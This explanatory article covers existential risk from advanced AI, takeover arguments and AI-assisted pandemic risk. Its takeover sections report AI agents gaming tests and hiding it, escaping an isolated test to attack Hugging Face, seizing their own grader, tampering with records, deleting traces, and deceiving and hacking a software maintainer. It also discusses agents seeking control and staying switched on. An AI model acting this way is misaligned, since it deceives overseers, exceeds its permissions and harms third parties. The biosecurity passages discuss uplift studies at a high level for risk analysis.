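# Existential Risk from Advanced AI, and Whether Civilisation Could Survive AI-Driven Shocks

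## What an existential catastrophe is, and how one could unfold

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. For most of history the only plausible causes were natural, such as the impact of a very large asteroid. Nuclear weapons added a human-made cause in the mid-twentieth century, and researchers have since added engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote as early as 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many other research leaders consider such an outcome highly unlikely, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025).

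AI could cause harm on a very large scale in several ways. AI systems might pursue goals of their own and take control from people. People might use AI to kill or sabotage. Institutions might hand over more and more decisions to AI until humans had little influence left, and economic disruption might make societies less able to cope with any of this. Many of these disasters would be terrible but recoverable, so it matters which outcomes count as permanent.

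### Three permanent outcomes

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. In his terms, a national recession is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he refined the wording to cover *premature* extinction and the loss of potential for *desirable* development. The first change accounts for the fact, explained by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down.

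Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By potential he means everything people could still achieve in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth should stay habitable, and perhaps beyond the Earth after that. He distinguishes a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can undo.

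Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress how much this would take in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint that breaks the possible paths to extinction into steps. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived.

Civilisational collapse is a large, lasting loss of the institutions, industry and technology that sustain modern societies, though many people may survive it. It is existential only if it is both global and irreversible, as the reference pages of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, state. A collapse could leave societies poor and fragmented for centuries without being existential, provided they eventually rebuilt, and what they rebuilt would not have to resemble the present. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of an irreversible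 collapse in which a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that people can never restore civilisation and live as foragers from then on.

Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but loses its influence over its own future and never regains it. This overlaps with Ord's unrecoverable dystopia but is not identical to it. As the EA Forum summarises it, his typology includes dystopias that none, some or most of their inhabitants want, and one of his examples is a global totalitarian regime. Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment by the loss of influence, whether or not people are miserable. People might be numerous, healthy and materially prosperous, yet have no practical way to change the objectives that AI systems pursue or the rules those systems operate under.

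These definitions rest on judgements about value. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential catastrophe by lost value ties the field to one group's values, and it proposes studying how such disasters happen separately from the ethics of extinction. The objection is strongest for disempowerment, because someone has to decide whose influence matters and which kinds. It is weaker for extinction and collapse, which can be described without first agreeing on how bad they would be.

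It is also debatable who counts as "humanity". Bostrom and Ord both include whatever our species might evolve into, according to a comparison of their definitions written for the research group Convergence Analysis. Greaves goes further, holding that our replacement by another kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors were intelligent and sentient. More cautiously, Sienicki and Sienicki class biological extinction as existential, assuming that it would end humanity's prospects, and they say that anyone who drops this assumption must redo the classification.

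### Disasters that leave a way back

A global catastrophe is serious worldwide harm from which recovery may be possible, though ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the term has no crisp definition. Bostrom's examples of global harms that humanity can endure are a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, and major worldwide recessions. Ord likewise excludes new dark ages from his study of existential risk. Both consider such events serious but do not count them as existential, because later generations could still repair the damage.

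An ordinary economic shock is much smaller than an existential catastrophe. Output falls, firms close and people lose their jobs, but the skills, machines and institutions behind production mostly remain, and output recovers. AI might cause a longer and deeper shock by displacing a large share of human labour. Even so, Ord described mass unemployment to Fitch as a risk factor, meaning something that does not itself destroy humanity's potential but raises the danger from other sources. He was concerned that governments under strain might turn to extreme ideologies, and that international tension might leave the world less able to deal with a real existential threat.

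Permanence is hard to establish, even after the event. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has just seized power with the help of AI. Observers would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but they could not be certain, because the regime might still fall. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that survivors of a collapse who have not recovered by a certain date might still be able to recover later. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent therefore needs to explain what prevents recovery, however severe the damage.

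### From an initial event to permanent loss

Suppose that a terrorist group releases an engineered virus. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), use this case to show how many things have to go wrong before a disaster kills everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki set out a similar sequence for AI, which in slightly simplified form has six links:

*initial event → spread → failure to stop it → civilisation-scale damage → failure to recover → permanent loss*

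In the example, the initial event is the release of the virus. AI would matter if it gave the group uplift, which is the difference between what someone can do with AI and what they can do with other available resources. The virus then has to spread. Failures of technology can spread too, although a common-mode failure hardly needs to, because many systems fail at once when they depend on the same component, such as an AI model that thousands of organisations use. Next, public authorities and companies have to fail to contain the harm while it is still limited. Deaths and breakdowns then have to reach the scale at which food supply, power and government stop working across much of the world. Finally, either everyone has to die or the survivors have to be unable to rebuild.

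Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors group the obstacles between an initial event and human extinction into three layers of defence. Prevention keeps the event from happening, response keeps it from growing into a global catastrophe, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. More broadly, resilience is a society's capacity to absorb a shock, keep essential services going and recover. The last layer is stronger than it may look, because people live scattered over the planet, some have no outside contact for months at a time, and some have several years' worth of stored food. Extinction is most likely where all three layers are weak, so Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors usually favour dividing money among them over spending it all on prevention.

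How to prevent a catastrophe depends on how it starts. A small group may do harm on purpose, cause an accident it knew was possible, or stumble on a danger it had not foreseen. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention advanced AI as a possible example of an unforeseen danger. Large numbers of people may also carry on with something they know is dangerous because nobody wants to stop alone. Competition between AI developers could take that form, and preventing it might require an agreement between companies rather than the screening used against terrorists.

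Each link in the chain needs its own evidence, as the example of nuclear war shows. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one group of modellers who estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, while another group expects less soot in the atmosphere and milder effects. Even given the higher estimate, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Five billion deaths would undoubtedly be civilisation-scale damage, but the last two links in the chain would still lack support.

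An AI system's ability to answer difficult laboratory questions is some evidence about the initial event in the chain, but it does not establish that a user could carry out the work, that a pathogen would spread, or that health services would fail to contain it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a high score on a reasoning test does not show that a system can plan and act reliably, although several moderate abilities may together produce effective action if someone combines them in the right set-up.

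The six links are not independent, though, so multiplying their modest probabilities as if they were would understate the risk. A disaster that overwhelms the response may also destroy the means of recovery, because both depend on the same power grids, hospitals and governments. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins observe that many of the threats they review are unlikely to wipe out humanity on their own, but that one catastrophe may trigger or coincide with another. Such combinations probably made some past mass extinctions as severe as they were.

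Sienicki and Sienicki write the overall risk in a form that avoids the error. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let *Q* be the probability that, once *C* has happened, humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes. Then

*P*(existential) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(existential without *C*)

With invented values of 10% for the probability of *C* and 95% for *Q*, the first term would be 0.5%. The formula does not assume that recovery is independent of the catastrophe, because *Q* is conditional on the catastrophe happening. In this example, halving either the chance of the catastrophe or the chance of failing to recover from it would reduce the first term by the same amount, which is why preparing for recovery matters as much as prevention.

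The last term covers futures in which humanity loses its potential without any such disaster. Gradual disempowerment is the main candidate. Companies, public offices and individuals might delegate decisions to AI systems because they are faster, cheaper or more accurate. Each choice might be sensible on its own, but together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. Ministers and boards might keep their formal authority long after losing any practical ability to use it.

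Such a process involves no outbreak or blackout for anyone to respond to, so the middle layer of defence may never be used. Its outcome must still be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. People who delegate remain in charge as long as they can overrule the system, replace it or rewrite its instructions. Heavy dependence on AI is evidence for the early part of this route, but the case for an existential catastrophe must also explain how every realistic means of reversing that dependence would disappear.

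### What AI systems are, and what they can do

Developers train a modern AI model on very large amounts of data and adjust it until it performs well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A simple chatbot answers a question and stops, while an AI agent carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a program for writing code. The agent chooses an action, looks at the result and continues, with little or no human direction at each step. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that how much freedom an agent has is separate from how well it uses that freedom. A clumsy agent with wide permissions may do more damage than a capable one under close supervision.

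Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because a system may do well by the standard its developers set and still do something none of them wanted. In an early example from Bostrom, a machine is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. The machine does this because more resources help it reach its goal, not because it is hostile. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. An AI takeover is a specific case in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens in the world and people cannot stop them.

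Bostrom imagined his machine as superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has demonstrated such a system. One possible path to it is automating AI research. If AI systems took over designing, programming and testing their successors, each generation could help to build the next, and progress might become much faster than human researchers could manage alone. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to evaluate, monitor and interrupt them. Neither has an agreed unit of measurement. A widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they currently need to be, but faster research would leave less time to check.

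METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates a model by the length of task it can complete by itself half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. By that measure, the leading models have improved quickly for several years. But many catastrophe scenarios depend on abilities that no system has yet demonstrated, as Sienicki and Sienicki wrote in October 2026. Tests of this kind also cover only tasks that people chose. What an agent does beyond those tasks depends on its access and on the strength of the barriers around it. For example, in a series of incidents from May to July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

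## How AI systems could take control from people

An AI takeover would begin with systems that people had built and trained for ordinary purposes. In the Hinton Lectures, three public talks given in Toronto in November 2026, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained how such systems could end up in control of the world. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and made chatbots such as ChatGPT practical. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. In the published version, he says that after a takeover even the US president would be as powerless to stop the AI systems as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thinks the risk of a takeover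 within the next three years is high.

The argument is that AI systems may learn to pursue high scores by means nobody intended, because training rewards high scores. Resources and freedom from interference would help them do this, as they help with almost any goal. Automated AI research could make systems far more capable before people learn to supervise them, and very large numbers of fast agents could then overpower the institutions that might have stopped them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has assigned probabilities to the steps of a similar argument. Good evidence shows that training can encourage cheating, but the claim that AI systems could defeat human institutions is based almost entirely on extrapolation.

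### How training can encourage cheating

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, another AI model or a program that checks the answer. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. A coding agent that has to make a program pass a set of tests can repair the program or alter the tests. A grader that checks only whether the tests pass will reward both equally.

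Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that some users report a model altering the tests, admitting its mistake when they complained, and then altering the tests again and hiding it. Soares concludes that the model in some sense knows what its users want and does something else. The apology is weak evidence for that, because a model can produce one without changing how it works, but the concealment is harder to explain as confusion.

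Punishing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, according to Christiano and Wiblin. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in five and earns one point when it does, so honest work earns 0.2 points on average. Cheating earns one point unless the grader notices, in which case the model loses a point. If the grader notices 30% of the time, cheating earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, twice as much as honest work. A subtler method that the grader notices only 10% of the time earns an average of 0.8 points. Training against this grader would therefore favour subtle cheating over both clumsy cheating and honesty.

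If a grader caught half of all cheating, cheating would gain a model nothing on average and honest work would score higher, so better graders are an obvious remedy. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects them to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. In October he told BetaKit, in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, that RLHF, his own invention, is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point. RLHF depends on human ratings, and people can rate only work they are able to judge.

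Researchers and users have seen AI systems cheat in this way many times, but what the cheating implies about a system's goals is less clear. A model may have learned a general tendency to seek high scores, or a collection of tricks that work in particular tests. Its behaviour would look much the same in either case until it faced an unfamiliar situation. Only a general tendency would give it a reason to seek control over anything beyond the tests.

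### Why a system might seek control

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with something else. In *New Hinton Interview*, transcribed by Aldred, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives the example of someone who wants to get to America and first has to reach the airport. An AI agent also has to set itself smaller goals, and Hinton expects it to discover that gaining more control helps with nearly all of the goals people give it. Staying switched on helps too, because an agent cannot finish its task once someone shuts it down. Like Bostrom's machine that turned the solar system into a calculator, such an agent need not be hostile.

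Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire for power. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that humans seek dominance because they evolved as social animals that competed for survival and status. An AI system has no such history, so in their view it would have no reason to seek dominance unless people gave it one.

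LeCun's argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes that machines will resemble ambitious humans, but it does not address Hinton's concern about an agent that seeks control only as a means of doing what people asked. LeCun also replies that engineers can design systems with fixed objectives and built-in safety limits. The disagreement then depends on whether developers can choose what a system pursues. The evidence of cheating suggests that they cannot yet do so reliably with present training methods, though little can be inferred from it about systems built on different principles, such as those LeCun favours.

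Even so, not every system will necessarily seek as much control as possible. An agent with a small task and a short deadline may have nothing to gain from controlling a company, and the attempt might be more likely to fail than the task itself. Christiano's argument therefore depends on how pursuing a score could escalate. The surest way to get a high score on a very difficult task may be to take over the grading. But people could discover and reverse this, so the system would have a reason to hide what it had done and prevent anyone from undoing it. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that such systems would prefer people to be distracted, or fewer people to be paying attention.

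Zvi Mowshowitz, who broadly shares Christiano's concern, lists on his site thezvi several ways this escalation could stop. The system might collect its reward and not seek any further control. It might judge the risks too great, or people might notice the problem while fixing it was still practical. Mowshowitz suspects that many people doubt such an incident could escalate at all. That doubt is reasonable, because a system that has taken over its own grading already has the score. It would go further only if its goals included keeping that score or obtaining future ones.

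### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well new models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for developers.

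METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Christiano gave a similar account in Toronto, according to El Diario de Sonora. He said the agents learned that cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks, and that they would lose marks if the evaluators caught them. They went onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. Within a week they effectively controlled parts of OpenAI's internal systems and had begun to give themselves high scores. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) adds that they tampered with records and obtained administrator access to the system that ran the test. Many of the agents also deleted traces of their activity, according to MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo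 da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It later paused part of its training for two weeks. People regained control, but OpenAI took a week to connect the attack with its own test. Christiano told BetaKit that this and similar incidents had caused "very small-scale harms".

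According to Christiano and Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents found an unintended route to high scores, got past the barriers around them, worked together, and gained control of the system meant to judge them. Christiano thinks the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take complete control.

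Christiano did have an example of an AI agent that treated a person as an obstacle. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts his description of a test of Anthropic's model Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. A Claude agent released malicious code to complete a challenge, and the person who maintained the software was blocking it. The agent concealed what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. This was a different model in a different test, and Field's report relies on Christiano's account. But it suggests that agents can already deceive and pressure a person in order to complete a task, without being asked to.

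These incidents are good evidence that agents can pursue a score by unintended means. The OpenAI agents also sought something of instrumental value, gaining access to other computers because it helped them with the test. But nobody has observed an AI system trying to gain lasting control over people. El Diario de Sonora reports that Christiano is concerned the same kind of failure might occur with the AI systems of 2028. To argue from the attack to a takeover, he has to assume that the systems will be much more capable and that the cheating will grow in scope as they improve.

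Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert, is more hopeful. He told Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that he expects security failures of this kind to give people many chances to learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop the development of dangerous systems. The Hugging Face attack partly supports his view, because it led to published investigations and a pause in training before anyone suffered serious harm. His argument is weaker for systems that can hide their failures, which the agents in this attack were already trying to do.

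### AI research that speeds itself up

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, doubts that companies will have time to improve their tests and barriers gradually, as they could if AI systems remained at their present level. He cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to do all of its own research within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years. Once AI systems do the research, any improvement in how developers train them also makes them better researchers and allows more of them to run on the same computers.

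Even if AI systems do all the AI research, progress may not accelerate, because discoveries also become harder to make. Suppose that each time the AI research workforce doubles its output, the next doubling requires *k* times as much work as the last. The workforce now works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes *k*/2 times as long. If *k* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes four months, the next takes three, the one after that a little over two, and so on. If *k* is 3, the doublings take four months, then six, then nine, and progress slows. An intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid growth in AI capability that feeds on itself, requires *k* to stay below 2 for a long time.

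A shortage of computing power could prevent that. New training methods need experiments, and experiments need chips, which a company cannot double just because its AI researchers have become more productive. A larger workforce might just wait for the same machines. Christiano considers the evidence very uncertain but thinks the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both the shortage of computing power and the growing difficulty of research. In that case, he writes, six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the appearance of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

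Christiano supported this in his second lecture with several signs that progress is already accelerating. Infobae reports that he cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of jobs that would take a freelance worker about ten hours. AI systems now completed about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. He also claimed that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. In two months he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, though he described the data as low-confidence.

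Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, while testing a new training method may take a long and expensive experiment. Christiano acknowledged part of this problem in the same lecture, saying that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but that companies are investing much more in automating it (BetaKit, 2026).

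The most direct evidence comes from inside the companies, and outsiders cannot check it. According to Infobae, three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a conclusion similar to Christiano's, but they could not publish the results. Christiano, in a passage quoted by thezvi, says the available data are consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled within six to twelve months. Patel asked him why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if that was true. Sales could lag behind research for many reasons, so the slowdown does not refute the claim, but faster research is not the same as greater power in the world.

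Faster progress would matter less if oversight improved at the same rate. Christiano told BetaKit in October that much of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems. That could work well if the reviewing systems were trustworthy. But many safety schemes rely on one AI system to monitor another, and the researcher Carl Shulman told Patel in 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that if similar training has given all of them an interest in taking over, they could wait for an opportunity and act together. This would be a common-mode failure, in which the same flaw compromises both the supervised system and its supervisor.

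Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, has long argued that systems based on language models are too unreliable to justify the claims people make about them. They make elementary errors and often fail when a situation differs from their training data. This unreliability makes both automated research and a takeover less likely, because small errors accumulate over a long project. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake. Even if AI systems now complete 40% of ten-hour jobs acceptably, they still fail at most of them.

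But an agent rarely needs a perfect run. It can check its work and try again, and hundreds of copies can try different approaches when only one has to succeed. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents with many weaknesses could still sustain a complex operation over several days. The jump from under 2% to about 40% also makes it unwise to treat today's error rate as permanent. Marcus's objection is strongest for plans that allow no second attempt. A bid for power may be one, because a failed attempt might alert everyone who could shut the AI system down.

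### Whether AI systems could overpower human institutions

Christiano told an audience in Toronto that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. He and Wiblin list hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as areas where Christiano expects these systems to have an advantage. AI agents have already carried out complex cyberattacks, and in Christiano's account of the Claude test, one tried to manipulate a person. He is describing what future systems might do with robots and new weapons.

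The number of agents matters as well as their ability. A government or company has a limited number of experts, who need sleep and take years to train, while an AI company can run as many copies of a capable agent as its computers can support. Copies could work on thousands of problems at once and immediately share what they learned. In the scenario that El Diario de Sonora reports, AI systems take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, gaining power at each stage until they displace humanity. In 2023, Shulman similarly thought that AI systems might seize physical infrastructure through cyberattacks, build robot armies, threaten people with biological weapons, and offer technology to countries that cooperated with them.

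Korman does not believe that intelligence in a data centre would be enough to take control from people. He told Shapira that humanity could "trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". When Shapira raised the number to a billion minds thinking ten times as fast as humans, Korman still said they would not be enough. He argued that if a company lost control of its systems, someone else would find out, and the government could destroy the data centre with drones. People do not usually win wars by being very clever, and an AI system depends at first on humans for electricity, cooling and spare parts.

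Shapira replied that nobody holds a button that would stop all of these AI systems. The objection also depends on people knowing which data centre to attack and agreeing to do it. If the agents had copied themselves to computers in many countries, destroying one building would achieve little. They would not need bodies at first, because they could pay, persuade or threaten people to act for them. Christiano adds that companies and countries would be reluctant to give up useful systems while their rivals kept theirs, and that AI systems could disrupt attempts to agree on an emergency shutdown.

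These replies show that a takeover need not begin with computers fighting soldiers, but not that AI systems would win. An agent trying to recruit allies or build weapons would face suspicious people, late deliveries and broken equipment, and faster thinking does not make a factory run equally fast. Nobody knows how far intelligence can make up for these limits, because nobody has observed a conflict of this kind. Hinton, whom Field also quotes, observes that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. That is a reason for concern, but the analogy is loose, because people choose how to build and power AI systems, and no animal had such a choice about humans.

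A successful takeover might not end in extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable. But he would consider the loss of human self-determination terrible even if everyone survived. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Marcus sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near term, although he thinks AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation more dangerous. Even if Marcus is right about extinction, people could still lose control to AI.

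Korman doubts that people would lose control permanently. He accepts that AI may do serious harm but asks why people could not then intervene. Christiano answers that a superintelligence would anticipate their attempts and be strong enough to defeat them. This depends on abilities that no AI system has yet shown. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents gained control of the system grading them, and OpenAI regained control of it.

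## AI-assisted pandemics

A person could use an AI system to help cause a catastrophe even if the system had no goals of its own. Experts discussing how someone might use AI to kill on a very large scale most often mention pathogens, because they spread by themselves. Several specialists in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) raise the case of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The gas could harm only people who came into contact with it, whereas a contagious virus could keep reaching new victims for months after its release, so even a small group might do enormous damage.

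Attacks with pathogens have nevertheless been very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI could remove this protection by making malicious people of ordinary ability more capable. The main concern is human attackers. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own.

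Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave the best-known recent warning. *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he told NBC in September that there has "never been a weapon as powerful" as ill-intentioned people with the latest AI tools. He did not mention biology in those remarks, but an essay he published in August lists bioterrorism among the main misuses of AI, according to Infobae. He gave no date and did not call such a disaster inevitable. He also said it would be "pretty hard to get to 100%", and a billion deaths would be a global catastrophe but would leave most of humanity alive.

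In a survey that TIME reported in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, to estimate the risk of a human-caused pandemic. Their average estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of experts on a difficult virology test. If the annual risk stayed constant, the risk over ten years would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. AI systems had just matched the experts on that test, which most of the forecasters had not expected before 2030. That mistake is a reason to treat their other estimates cautiously, as is the difficulty of forecasting such rare events.

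### What an attacker would need

An attacker would need knowledge, laboratory skill, materials and a way to release the pathogen. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a 30% chance of acquiring each of these, and so a 0.8% chance of acquiring all four. If AI raised the chance of having the right knowledge to 90%, the overall chance would triple, but only to 2.4%, because the other three obstacles would remain. A trained biologist may already have the skill and materials, so a little extra knowledge could help an expert more than a beginner.

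AI helps most clearly with knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, has a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who used AI scored 28%, above the experts but far below the models alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on a range of computer-based biology tasks. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

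David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, found that one chatbot gave him parts of an attack plan he had not asked about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to such reports by saying that the answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that experts still think an attack would take significant expertise. But beginners can struggle to find, judge and combine public information, and AI could save them most of that work.

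Researchers disagree about how much the need for laboratory skill protects against biological attacks. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that written instructions have been available for decades and that the hard part is carrying them out, which people learn by failing repeatedly alongside an experienced colleague. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that this treats very different skills as one. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They believe the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of attack is being considered. A trial can at least measure how much AI helps beginners with the basics.

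A chatbot cannot supply materials, but it might help someone organise purchases or hire others to do some of the work. Suppliers can refuse orders, so purchasing is a good point at which to stop an attack. There is very little public evidence on whether AI advice about releasing a pathogen would work, and no ethical experiment could provide it.

### What happened when novices tried it in a laboratory

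By early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. But it was unclear whether such knowledge would help a novice do the physical work, as a senior author of the first large laboratory trial explains in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). That trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), therefore randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. For eight weeks both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that imitate the process of producing a virus.

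The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that we can learn almost nothing from this difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written by the team that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet-only group and about 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

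Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. However, those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task on which the researchers could check this, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

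In some ways, the novices in the trial had an easier task than a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, simplified some of the work, and used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. A real attacker would have to arrange all of this and then join the separate tasks together. But the participants had only four-hour sessions over eight weeks and four hours of training in how to use AI, so someone with more time, or more practice at questioning a model, might have done better.

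A later analysis makes the result less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI for one of the three central tasks. According to the original coding, 56 people had made the right choices at the planning stage and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that weak hand skills had stopped the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to 41%. The people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, so the corrected rate could exaggerate how much good advice would help everyone else.

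Many of the bad plans came from the AI models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable but uncertain, because correct advice helps only if novices ask for it, recognise it and carry it out. The trial shows that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It cannot establish that newer models are safe, and its estimate of 1.4 is too uncertain to prove that they are dangerous.

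### The thresholds AI companies use

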